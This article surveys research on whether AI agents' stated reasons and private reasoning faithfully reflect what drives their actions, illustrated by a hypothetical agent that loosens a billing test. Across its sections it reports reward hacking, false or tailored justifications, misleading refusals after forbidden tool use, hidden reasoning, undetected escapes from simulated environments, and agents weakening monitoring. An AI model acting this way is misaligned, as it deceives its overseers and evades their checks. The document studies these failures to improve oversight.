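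Young tested 12 openly available models on 498 questions with six kinds of hint, and the hints influenced 10,276 answers. Faithfulness averaged 69.7 per cent, ranging from 39.7 per cent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's size had little to do with its faithfulness.

These higher figures don't show that models became more honest between the two studies. DeepSeek-R1 was in both studies and scored 74.8 per cent in Young's. To explain the difference, Young suggests that the hints were more explicit, the criterion for acknowledging them was broader, and the model may have changed.

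How often models acknowledged a hint also depended on its type. They acknowledged hints from unauthorised access in 79.4 per cent of influenced answers and the professor's opinion in 53.9 per cent, but acknowledged being told they had given the same answer in an earlier conversation in only 35.5 per cent. If agents in a team behave similarly, a repair agent may be more likely to report using a forbidden file than sticking with its earlier plan to be consistent.

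Hint tests usually ignore cases where the hint doesn't change the model's answer. *Measuring Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Faithfulness and Verbosity* found that models kept their correct answers despite a misleading hint in 67 to 76 per cent of cases, and that many still failed to mention the hint. This omission could leave a reviewer unaware of an attempt to influence the agent. But it is weak evidence of unfaithfulness, because a hint that didn't change the answer may have played no part in the decision.

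### Correcting for choices that would have happened anyway

A model's answers vary between attempts, so some switches to the hinted answer are not caused by the hint. *CRoS* (2026) reduces this problem by using wrong hints on open-ended questions that the model otherwise answers correctly, since a model is unlikely to give a particular wrong answer by chance. Another solution is to ask each question many times with and without the hint, then subtract the rate of the hinted answer without the hint from the rate with it.

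Suppose researchers give the repair agent the billing task 1,000 times, then another 1,000 times with the added comment "The lead agent thinks this test is too strict." The counts below are invented.

| | Without the comment | With the comment |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Agent loosens the test | 100 | 400 |
| Agent loosens the test and names the comment as a reason | Not applicable | 120 |

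Dividing 120 by 400 gives a faithfulness rate of 30 per cent. But the agent loosened the test in 100 runs without the comment, so about 100 of the 400 decisions might have happened anyway. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, correct for this with a formula from epidemiology. If *p*₁ is the rate of the behaviour with the influence and *p*₀ the rate without it, the share of cases that the influence must have affected is at least

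*R* = (*p*₁ − *p*₀) / *p*₁

Here *R* is (0.4 − 0.1) / 0.4, or 0.75, so the comment influenced at least 300 of the 400 decisions. The corrected score is the share of decisions that named the comment (0.30) divided by *R* and capped at 1, which gives 0.30 / 0.75, or 40 per cent.

The corrected score favours the agent because it assumes the comment had no influence on the 100 decisions that would have gone the same way without it. The comment may have influenced some of those too, and if it influenced all 400 decisions, the right figure is 30 per cent after all. The calculation also can't identify which 300 decisions depended on the comment, so it measures the agent's general tendency and doesn't show whether any particular justification is faithful.

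### What counts as acknowledging a hint

A hint test also needs a rule for deciding when a model has acknowledged the hint. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, scored the same 10,276 answers three ways. A search for telltale phrases rated 74.4 per cent of them faithful. When three language models also judged the answers in which the search had found nothing, the figure rose to 82.6 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4, which judged whether the hint was actually a reason for the answer, rated 69.7 per cent faithful.

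The disagreement was greatest for the professor's opinion, where the combined method rated 97.3 per cent of answers faithful and Claude Sonnet 4 only 53.9 per cent. Most of the difference came from texts that mentioned the professor but, in Claude's judgement, did not rely on the professor's view. The repair agent could do the same by writing, "The lead thinks the test is too strict, but I have compared it with the specification myself." A reader would learn about the lead's comment but not that the agent had based its decision on it.

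The choice of method changed which models looked most honest. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the 12 models under the combined method and seventh under Claude Sonnet 4, while OLMo-3.1-32B rose from ninth to third. Young didn't compare the methods with human labels, so the study can't show which is most accurate. A company comparing agents would at least have to score them all the same way.

### Changing the factor the agent called decisive

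Researchers can also start from the reason an agent gives. If the repair agent says it loosened the test because the specification allows a tolerance, they can change the specification to explicitly forbid one and rerun the task. If the agent still loosens the test, it probably had another reason.

If the plan changes when the researchers alter the specification, then the specification mattered, but other factors may have mattered too. If the plan stays the same, the agent may still have reported its reason truthfully, because it may have had two reasons that were each sufficient alone. To rule this out, the researchers would have to change the factors together as well as separately.

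Bürger and colleagues removed details from a task and checked whether the model had named the ones that mattered. In one task, Qwen3-8B, a small, openly available model, chose among ten thyroid diagnoses using 22 facts about a patient. The researchers sampled its reasoning at least 1,000 times with a given fact and 1,000 times without it.

Two facts stood out, the patient's sex and an entry labelled "query on thyroxine". Counting only cases where removing the fact made a clear difference, sex influenced at least 19 per cent of correct diagnoses and the thyroxine entry at least 24 per cent. The model almost never gave either as a reason. It often repeated all the patient's details at the start, so the researchers counted a fact as a reason only if the model used it in its argument.

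Sex can be medically relevant, so the diagnoses weren't necessarily biased. But a doctor who relied on the written reasoning would not have known that sex had affected them.

### Editing the reasoning

If private reasoning drives a decision, changing the reasoning should sometimes change the decision. Young recounts that Lanham and colleagues tested this in 2023 by cutting Claude models' reasoning short, adding mistakes to it and paraphrasing it. The answers depended on the reasoning much more for some tasks than for others.

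Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, used such edits to challenge the hint tests. They argue that a short text can't list everything that affected a decision, so reasoning that omits the hint may be incomplete rather than unfaithful. They ran hint tests on three small models and, as in earlier work, found that the reasoning didn't acknowledge the hint for at least 80 per cent of the answers it influenced. They then replaced that reasoning with three dots. Roughly 20 to 40 per cent of answers changed for Llama-3.2-3B with the professor hint, and mostly below 20 per cent changed for the other two models. Some of the reasoning that omitted the hint therefore still affected the answer, but much of it made no difference.

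To find out how the hint exerted its influence, they used mediation analysis, which separates an effect into a part that passes through the reasoning and a part that bypasses it. In the billing example, let *P*(prompt, reasoning) be the probability that the repair agent loosens the test, given a prompt and a piece of private reasoning. The two effects of the lead's comment are

direct effect = *P*(with comment, original reasoning) − *P*(without comment, original reasoning)

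indirect effect = *P*(without comment, new reasoning) − *P*(without comment, original reasoning)

Suppose the agent normally loosens the test 10 per cent of the time. If the researchers add the comment but keep the agent's original reasoning, the rate rises to 25 per cent, a direct effect of 15 percentage points. If they leave out the comment but insert the new reasoning, which the agent wrote after seeing the comment, the rate rises to 40 per cent, an indirect effect of 30 points. In this example, the comment worked mostly by changing what the agent wrote, even if the agent never mentioned the comment.

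Zaman and Srivastava found indirect effects for the professor hint in every combination of model and task, which is evidence that not all such reasoning is after-the-fact rationalisation. But if an argument about the specification moves the agent to loosen the test, someone reading the justification learns part of the real cause without learning that the lead's comment prompted the argument.

Their other argument is that models are more likely to acknowledge a hint when they get more attempts. With the professor hint, the chance that at least one of 16 samples acknowledged it was close to 90 per cent for Gemma-3-4B but below 50 per cent for the other two models. They take the increase as a sign of incompleteness, but it would also occur if a model had a small, fixed chance of mentioning the hint. At 10 per cent per attempt, 16 independent attempts would produce at least one acknowledgement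 about 81 per cent of the time. A test agent that receives one justification sees only one such attempt.

### Comparing the text with internal activity

Researchers with access to a model's internal workings can look for influences that its written reasoning leaves out. Zaman and Srivastava translated activity in the middle of Llama-3.2-3B's computation into the words it most resembled. Words related to the hint appeared in these translations even when the written reasoning never mentioned the Stanford professor from the hint. They tended to appear near the words "answer" and "however" and where the model began a numbered step. This suggests that the hint was active while the model wrote, but it doesn't prove that this activity changed the answer.

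A stronger test alters the internal activity. In Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026), in *Bypassing the Rationale*, the researchers ran a model with and without written reasoning. They copied internal activity from the run without reasoning into the positions where the other run had processed its reasoning, and measured how much less likely a reference answer became. As a control, they made the same kind of swap at random positions elsewhere in the text. Leaving aside adjustments for very small effects, their index for each layer of the model is

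(reasoning drop − control drop) / (reasoning drop + control drop)

with a minimum of zero. If swapping the reasoning lowers the measure of likelihood by 0.6 and the control swap lowers it by 0.2, the index is 0.4 / 0.8, or 0.5.

On a set of yes-or-no questions, the average index was 0.08 for Phi-4-mini-reasoning, less than 0.01 for phi-4 and zero for Qwen3-4B. Phi-4 is nearly four times the size of Phi-4-mini-reasoning but didn't have the same specialised training. A low index doesn't prove that a model didn't use its reasoning, because the model may have processed the text in an earlier layer and moved the information elsewhere before the swap.

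How much a model relies on its reasoning also seems to depend on the task. In *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models*, Li, Damianou and colleagues (2025) had Qwen3-4B judge whether requests for music playlists were harmful or hateful. They inserted flawed steps halfway through its reasoning and tracked an internal signal that distinguished safe requests from unsafe ones. The signal barely moved or soon recovered in easy cases, where the flawed steps didn't affect the decision, but the change lasted for several steps in hard cases, where they did.

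Li and colleagues sorted the cases by whether the flawed steps harmed the model's performance, so the internal signal helps confirm the sorting but doesn't explain what makes a case hard. Still, the same model can evidently use its reasoning to make one decision and write reasoning that doesn't affect another. Passing a test on simple questions therefore would not show that the repair agent reasons faithfully about a difficult bug, or the reverse.

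### Agents that named the danger and went ahead

An agent may describe a risk candidly and still take it. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) gave six models simulated tools in fields such as medicine, law and computer infrastructure. They asked the models for data that was off limits under the rules, often using prompts designed to manipulate them.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 made forbidden requests less often than the other models, largely because it used no tools in many runs. When it did make one, its private reasoning usually showed that it had recognised the attempt to manipulate it. This was true of 222 of the 254 unsafe runs that the researchers classified.

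In one run, the prompt asked the model to play an "evil confidant" who ignored security policies. The model identified this as a jailbreak, an attempt to talk it out of its safety rules, and decided not to help bypass security. It then chose to use the tools anyway and "let the access controls handle whether the user has permission", and requested four production secrets, including a database password. Separate software blocked the requests in this run, but they would have succeeded in the runs without that protection.

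The count of 222 is approximate, because it comes from a keyword classifier that the researchers hadn't checked against human judgements. In the legal scenarios, ordinary terms such as "privilege" may have triggered the classifier.

This reasoning may be faithful. The model may have gone ahead because it trusted the access controls, and a reviewer who read the text in time could have stopped it. But writing down the danger did not prevent the action, and a team that required agents to write reasons nobody reads would be hoping that the writing alone would do so.

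The models' final messages could also mislead the user. In 219 runs, about 5 per cent, a model tried to carry out a forbidden action despite instructions to check that every action was authorised, then refused the request in its final message. With instructions that encouraged tool use, 211 of GPT-5.2's 266 refusals followed such an attempt.

Some of these refusals may have been a change of course after the model had looked up the data. A colleague who read only the refusal would still have believed that the model had not looked up the data.

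### When unfaithful reasoning is still informative

A reviewer doesn't always need a complete account of an agent's reasons. It may be enough for the private reasoning to reveal dangerous behaviour, a property called monitorability. METR, which evaluates AI systems, made this case in August 2025. It gave models clues to questions they could not otherwise answer. METR's *June August 2025 progress report* (2025) found that when a model needed private reasoning to use a clue, that reasoning almost always contained enough information for an automated monitor to detect the clue's use.

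This is a reasonable reply to Chen and colleagues' results. A model can adopt a professor's answer without working anything out, so it doesn't have to mention the professor in its reasoning. Anthropic acknowledged that the questions weren't difficult enough to require written reasoning. If the repair agent could cheat only by decoding an encrypted file of expected totals, it would probably have to write out some of the steps, and someone reviewing its private reasoning could notice them.

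Bürger and colleagues show that the reply does not always hold. They looked at diagnoses that Qwen3-8B had less than a 1 per cent chance of getting right without written reasoning. The model could not have settled on these answers first and rationalised them afterwards, yet its reasoning almost never acknowledged the influence of the patient's sex.

The model may have needed the reasoning for other parts of the diagnosis and taken the patient's sex into account separately at the end. To test this, the researchers took reasoning written without the patient's sex and added that fact at the point where the model had settled on an answer. This produced only about 7 per cent of the fact's full effect. Sex had therefore influenced the diagnosis mainly by changing the reasoning, even though it did not appear there as a reason.

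Bürger and colleagues suggest that a model's reasoning becomes a reliable guide when the model has to devote many consecutive steps mainly to the factor in question. They haven't tested this, and their largest model had 31 billion parameters, far fewer than many leading models. But it would explain why METR's monitor did well, since decoding a clue takes several steps of its own, while a small bias can be spread across steps about something else.

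For the coding team, this means an agent's private reasoning is more likely to reveal a complicated exploit than a slight preference for the lead agent's opinion. It would also be little help in detecting a simple exploit, such as loosening a test, because the agent can choose that without working anything out.

### What remains unproved about justifications to peers

Most of this evidence concerns private reasoning on question-answering tasks. The repair agent's justification has a reader who can reject the plan, which gives the agent a possible motive to leave things out. Even good results on the existing tests would leave important questions about it unanswered:

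| If the repair agent... | Researchers still would not know... |
|---|---|
| acknowledges a planted comment in its private reasoning | whether it would tell the test agent about the comment, or acknowledge influences that nobody planted |
| changes its plan when the specification it cited changes | whether it had other reasons that it kept from the test agent |
| changes its plan when someone edits its private reasoning | whether that reasoning was accurate, or whether the justification repeats it |
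| draws on its private reasoning internally | whether it would give a reader the same reasons |

Young's data allow a rough comparison between models' private reasoning and their final answers. A keyword search found mentions of the hint in about 87.5 per cent of the private reasoning but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 and 0 per cent. Young interprets this as systematic suppression. However, the prompt told the models to select an answer and did not ask them to justify it, so some may simply have kept their replies short.

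In Perrault and Wilder's cooperation experiment, models had to state a reason, and the stated reason sometimes left out what had changed their behaviour. But the experiment didn't test whether models would give different reasons if a peer could reject their choices.

A direct test could use the billing team. Researchers would add the lead agent's comment to half the runs and ask for a justification in all of them. In some runs, they would tell the repair agent that the test agent could reject its plan. In others, they would tell it that the justification would be logged and could not affect the decision. They would measure how often the comment changed the plan, then check whether the private reasoning and the justification mentioned the comment.

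If the agent credited the comment in its private reasoning equally often in both conditions, but left it out of its justification more often when the test agent could reject the plan, it would be tailoring its account to its reader. A preference for short answers would not explain the difference. If the agent mentioned the comment in neither text, the researchers could conclude that its account was incomplete, but they would need evidence from inside the model to tell whether it left the comment out knowingly or was sincerely mistaken about its reasons.

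## How training changes what agents say about their reasons

An agent can learn to tailor its stated reasons to its reader without anyone intending it to. If its reward depends on getting its plans accepted, training reinforces persuasive wording as well as good planning.

### Acceptance and accuracy

Suppose the repair agent from the billing example earns 1 point if the reviewer accepts its plan and the test then passes, and 0 otherwise. Correcting the rounding succeeds in 60 per cent of attempts, while loosening the test always makes it pass. The figures below are invented.

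| Plan and justification | Chance of acceptance | Chance that the test passes | Average reward | Accurate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrects the rounding and says so | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.54 | Yes |
| Loosens the test and admits that this was quicker | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.05 | Yes |
| Loosens the test and calls it too strict | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.60 | No |

Training would favour the false justification. A reviewer who read the specification might accept that justification only 20 per cent of the time, which would cut its average reward to 0.20 and make the honest repair the best choice. Rewarding acceptance can therefore encourage good plans if reviewers catch most false claims. But neither reviewer gives the agent any reason to admit that it loosened the test to save time.

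A reward for accuracy would give the first two justifications the same score and the third a lower one. Such a reward is harder to provide than one for acceptance, because developers have to know why the agent chose its plan. They know this only in special cases, such as hint tests, where they planted the influence themselves, whereas they can score every plan by whether it was accepted.

### What private reasoning reveals

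Private reasoning can be very useful to a reviewer when nobody has trained it to look good. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker and colleagues at OpenAI studied a reasoning model that had learned, during training, two exploits that let it pass coding tests without solving the task. GPT-4o, a weaker model, caught 95 per cent of the exploits when it could read the private reasoning, and 60 per cent when it saw only the model's actions and outputs. When the researchers penalised reasoning that revealed cheating, admissions fell more than the cheating did.

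Anthropic's classifier, by contrast, did worse when it could read the agent's messages and tool results. This may be because the messages were written to satisfy a reader, while the private reasoning in Baker and colleagues' first test was not. The tasks also differed: GPT-4o had to detect two known exploits, while the classifier had to judge whether a user had authorised an action.

Developers can accidentally put pressure on a model's private reasoning. OpenAI found that it had unintentionally graded this text while training some of its models, and concluded that the effect on monitorability was probably small. Redwood Research judged in *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80 per cent of the extra concern the incident would otherwise have caused.

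### When a model has to write its reasoning

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak et al., 2025) distinguishes tasks that a model must write out its reasoning to complete from tasks where it only tends to do so.

The first case follows from the design of most language models. They are transformers, which pass each piece of text through a fixed number of layers of calculation. Results from later layers can return to earlier ones only through the text the model writes, so the model has to use that text as working memory for long calculations.

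Suppose a model can carry out 100 steps, each depending on the one before, between one piece of text and the next. A task that needs 1,000 such steps takes at least ten rounds, so the model must write down intermediate results at least nine times. A reviewer can read those results, although the model might write them in a form that is hard to follow.

Loosening a test takes very little calculation, so if the repair agent first writes "changing the test is quicker", it does so out of habit, and training can change that habit. Even when a model needs to write out its reasoning, it may not name everything that influenced it, as Bürger and colleagues found with the thyroid diagnoses.

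### Measuring how easily a monitor can catch a model

OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* measures monitorability by multiplying how often the monitor flags a behaviour when it is present by how often it clears cases where the behaviour is absent. A monitor that catches 90 per cent of cheating and clears 80 per cent of honest work scores 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.72. A monitor that flags everything catches all the cheating but scores zero, because it clears no honest work.

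OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that monitoring a model's private reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring its actions and outputs alone. In the paper's tests, longer reasoning was easier to monitor, and asking the model follow-up questions gave the monitor more information.

OpenAI also tracks two indirect measures. The first is how hard a task a model can do without writing out its reasoning. As this ability grows, the model needs written reasoning for fewer tasks. The second is controllability, or how well a model can follow instructions about the content and style of its private reasoning. A model with high controllability could leave signs of misconduct out of that reasoning if it were inclined to.

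OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* (March 2026) tested how often 13 reasoning models followed instructions about their private reasoning, such as to write it only in lowercase letters. It used more than 13,000 tasks, each pairing a problem from an existing test with one of these instructions. Compliance ranged from 0.1 to 15.4 per cent across the models.

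*Reasoning Models Struggle to Control their Chains of Thought* gives the example of telling a model to solve a genetics problem without using the word "chromosome". Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed instructions like this only 5 per cent of the time. The models generally understood what the researchers wanted. They often noted in their reasoning that they were breaking the instruction, but kept breaking it.

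Larger models had somewhat more control, but all models had less when they reasoned for longer. Telling models that someone was monitoring them raised their scores slightly. Reinforcement learning on mathematics problems cut controllability by more than a factor of ten in one small open model, OLMo-3-7B.

These tasks measure how well a model obeys a user's instruction, but the worry is that a model might shape its reasoning for its own ends. OpenAI acknowledges this difference and says that testing a narrow set of instructions might overestimate or underestimate a model's control over its reasoning.

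Low scores may also be easy to raise. METR (2026) fine-tuned models on a different set of tasks to follow instructions in their reasoning, and the models' scores on OpenAI's test rose by an average of 5.9 per cent. The increase was still 5.0 per cent after METR removed an instruction that closely resembled one in the training set. METR did not establish what this would mean for agents working over many turns.

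### How monitorability changed during 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) reported that it performed better than earlier models but was harder to monitor. According to *Astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary on OpenAI's safety documentation, the model could do much more without written reasoning and could control the reasoning it did write much better. OpenAI attributed the decline in monitorability to greater capability and denied that architectural changes or direct pressure on the reasoning had caused it. Another possible cause, according to the commentary, is that training data may now contain many descriptions of AI companies monitoring private reasoning.

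Two months later, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examined four possible influences. Better pretraining and some architectural changes made models more capable without written reasoning. Reinforcement learning and training on data generated by other models could increase controllability.

Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text. Developers measure how well it does so by its perplexity:

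perplexity = exp(−average of ln *p*)

where *p* is the probability that the model gave to each piece of text that actually came next. If *p* is always 1/8, the perplexity is 8, and if the model improves so that *p* is always 1/4, the perplexity falls to 4. Lower perplexity is what developers want from pretraining, and it made models better at solving problems without writing anything down.

draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collected further evidence of this link and called on all leading developers to publish both figures for their models. The evidence is a strong correlation. Better pretraining may also come with other changes that help a model work without writing.

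The architectural finding fits Korbak and colleagues' account of working memory. Some newer designs run the same layers several times before producing each piece of text. If the model in the earlier example ran its layers four times, it could carry out 400 dependent steps in one round. The 1,000-step task would then take three rounds instead of ten, and the model would need to write intermediate results only twice.

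The finding on reinforcement learning seems to conflict with the March result for OLMo-3-7B, perhaps because the effect depends on what the training rewards. Training on mathematics alone does little to reward a model for controlling its wording, while other tasks may teach it to follow instructions more closely, including in its reasoning. OpenAI calls both measures imperfect but concludes that as models become more intelligent, they will be harder to monitor through their reasoning.

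The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, reached a similar view from its tests of models before release. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, found that many of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening, some faster than they had expected. A Chinese news story, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), gives the main figures:

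| What AISI tested | Earlier models | Recent models |
|---|---|---|
| Hardest mathematics problems solved without written working, by the time a strong competition student would need | About 6 minutes | About 40 minutes (GPT-6 Astra) |
| Attempts to leave a simulated restricted environment that succeeded without an alarm | Under 15% | 45% (Claude Mythos 5.2), 32% (an unidentified model) |

The second test used the weakest of the simulated environments and a monitor that saw the models' actions but not their reasoning. AISI left out runs in which the model refused to try, and Mythos 5.2 refused in 64 per cent of runs. If it refused equally often in the weakest environment, no more than about 16 per cent of all its runs there ended in an undetected escape. AISI also tested a pre-release version of the model with safeguards switched off. The monitor caught nearly all the attempts that required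 the most complicated actions.

Recent models were also better than earlier ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when instructed to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. The results don't show how often models leave content out in ordinary use. Some models seemed aware that they might have an audience even in their private text. Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was in an evaluation in 96 per cent of runs of one test, and Gemini 4 Argon wrote that evaluators were reading its reasoning. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning once they learned that a monitor was watching.

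Private reasoning is still useful evidence. Some of OpenAI's agents tried to alter their own activity records and to weaken the monitoring of internal work, but their reasoning remained transparent in those cases. AISI thinks monitoring works best where misconduct is hard to hide or requires long reasoning.

### Rewarding an honest report separately

If models need to write out less of their reasoning, developers might instead train them to give accurate reports. In *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (2025), Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to add a "confession" after its answer, reporting whether it had followed the letter and spirit of its instructions. A judge scored the confession only for honesty, and this score did not affect the reward for the answer.

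Suppose the repair agent loosens the test and earns 1 point for passing it. If it then confesses, it earns a second point. If it denies cheating and the judge sees through the denial, it stays at 1. But if the agent lost its first point for admitting the cheat, confessing would leave it with only 1 point, while a successful denial would leave it with 2.

Even with separate rewards, a denial that fools the judge earns as much reward as an honest confession, so the method relies on honesty being the easier way to score well. That seems plausible when the agent knows what it did, since an accurate report takes less effort than a convincing false one.

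Across tests designed to provoke misconduct, the model broke its instructions and then failed to confess in an average of 4.4 per cent of cases. Training made the model's confessions only modestly more honest, partly because it often confessed even before training. The training was not meant to reduce misconduct.

Models also can't confess to faults they don't recognise. In 2026, AISI asked models about cheating they had attempted, and the models often said it was allowed, even when they acknowledged what they had done. AISI suggests some may have misunderstood the rules. If a judge accepts sincere misunderstandings as honest, this problem remains, but penalising them might teach models to confess to anything that looks suspicious.

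A confession comes after the act, so it could help the billing team find and undo a loosened test but, unlike a justification, could not stop the plan. The team could ask for both, but it would then be important not to let past confessions affect whether a plan is accepted, because an agent that lost approvals by confessing would have a reason to stop confessing.

### Teaching models to name what influenced them

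In *Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025), Turpin and colleagues, whose earlier work introduced hint tests, trained a model to acknowledge in its private reasoning when a cue in the prompt had affected its answer. They first trained it to imitate examples of such acknowledgements. They then used reinforcement learning on tasks where following new kinds of cue led to wrong answers but earned a high reward.

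The model acknowledged a cue's influence in 8 per cent of cases before the first stage, 42 per cent after it, and 94 per cent after reinforcement learning. By the end, 6 per cent of its responses were undisclosed exploits, compared with 88 per cent for a model that skipped the first stage and 99 per cent for one trained in that stage to resist the cues.

Training improved the model's disclosure of the cues, but the model kept using them. This is still a large gain for reviewers, because somebody can correct an exploit that the model discloses. The gain may not survive every kind of later training, however. The reinforcement learning rewarded answers and did not penalize admissions. A developer who took away reward because of the admissions would bring back the pressure that Baker and colleagues studied.

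A model could also satisfy such training by mentioning every cue it sees, including those that made no difference. Readers would then have trouble telling which cues had influenced it. To discourage this, the training examples would need to include cues that the model noticed but did not follow, with reasoning that correctly says so.

### Training explanations to predict behaviour

A good explanation should allow a reader to predict what the agent would do if the circumstances changed. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should train models for this kind of self-consistency. They define a function *φ* that compares a model's responses to related inputs and gives a higher score to more consistent ones. In a simple version, *φ* is 0 if the responses are consistent and −1 if they are not. Training then aims for a high value of

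ordinary objective + *λ* × average of *φ*

where *λ* sets how much consistency counts. One of the responses can be the model's description of its own behaviour.

Suppose the repair agent loosens a test and explains, "I would have left it alone if the specification forbade a tolerance." The researchers add that ban to the specification and run the task ten times. If the agent leaves the test alone in seven runs and loosens it in the other three, the average of *φ* is −0.3.

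Training can improve this score by correcting the explanation, so that the agent says it would usually leave the test alone, or by changing the behaviour, so that the agent always does what it said it would. Pres and colleagues call the first aim self-description and the second self-alignment. Self-alignment is close to what a team hopes for when it requires justifications, because it would make an agent act on the reasons it gives.

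Their paper argues for this approach and draws on earlier experiments. In one, *Self-Interpretability* (2025), Plunkett and colleagues trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to make choices according to hidden preferences, such as how much weight to give natural light relative to quiet surroundings when choosing a flat. The models could report these preferences fairly accurately. Further training on correct reports improved their accuracy, including on decisions that this training did not cover.

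The experimenters could score those reports because they had set the preferences themselves. For most decisions, developers would have to test a model's explanations by altering its inputs, and the model could learn to give explanations that no test can contradict, such as "I weighed all the relevant facts." Pres and colleagues keep the ordinary objective in the formula to prevent trivial solutions, but vague explanations might still score well unless the training also rewarded specific predictions.

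A consistent agent can still behave badly. For example, it might say that it loosens every test it finds inconvenient, and then do so. Pres and colleagues also cite an experiment in which consistency training made models more sycophantic.

Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe a related method that rewards private reasoning for being informative about the model's own output. The measure is mutual information, the amount by which reading one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

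information = uncertainty about the output − uncertainty that remains after reading the reasoning

If the repair agent loosens the test half the time, a reader starts with 1 bit of uncertainty about the choice, as with a coin toss. If the agent's reasoning always reveals the choice, it provides the full bit. If it only lets the reader predict the choice with 90 per cent confidence, about 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain, so it provides about 0.53 bits.

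The method needs no monitor and no labelled examples of misconduct, so the model isn't learning to satisfy a particular reviewer. Bakker, Anwar and their co-workers tried it on three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor because of other training, and it made the reasoning easier to monitor in all three. In models without this problem, it made unsafe responses easier to predict from the reasoning.

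However, predicting a choice is different from explaining it. An agent that writes "I will loosen the test" says exactly what it will do but gives no reason. That would be enough for a reviewer who only has to stop the edit, but it wouldn't help a team that wanted to know whether the lead agent's comment had caused it.

### Deciding which text to train

Developers who require justifications have to decide whether to reward the private reasoning, the public justification, or both. OpenAI has committed to putting no direct training pressure on the private reasoning of its leading models. Guan and colleagues took a similar precaution in the reinforcement learning stage of deliberative alignment by hiding the private reasoning from the model that judged each answer.

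Under this arrangement, only the repair agent's justification would be under pressure to be acceptable, and reviewers could compare it with the agent's private reasoning to catch false claims. Developers could reward the agent for what they can verify in the justification, such as accurate quotes from the specification and a complete list of the files it changed.

Leaving private reasoning untrained has drawbacks. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, notes in an issue brief that rewarding good individual reasoning steps might make models safer, which could justify some loss of monitorability. A strict rule against training private reasoning would also exclude Turpin and colleagues' method and Bakker and Anwar's, which both train it with the aim of making it more informative. A developer might allow training that rewards disclosure and forbid training that rewards innocent-looking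 reasoning, but would have to check that the first didn't turn into the second.

The two texts are also not fully separate. The same model writes both, so a habit it learns in its public justifications may carry over into its private reasoning. Even unrewarded reasoning can become less informative as models learn to do more without it.

Developers can also undo the separation by using private reasoning to choose which versions of an agent to keep. Suppose they never score the repair agent's private reasoning, but discard any version whose reasoning mentions loosening tests and keep training the others. They may end up with an agent that leaves tests alone, or with one that loosens them without mentioning it. They would have to look at the test files to tell which.
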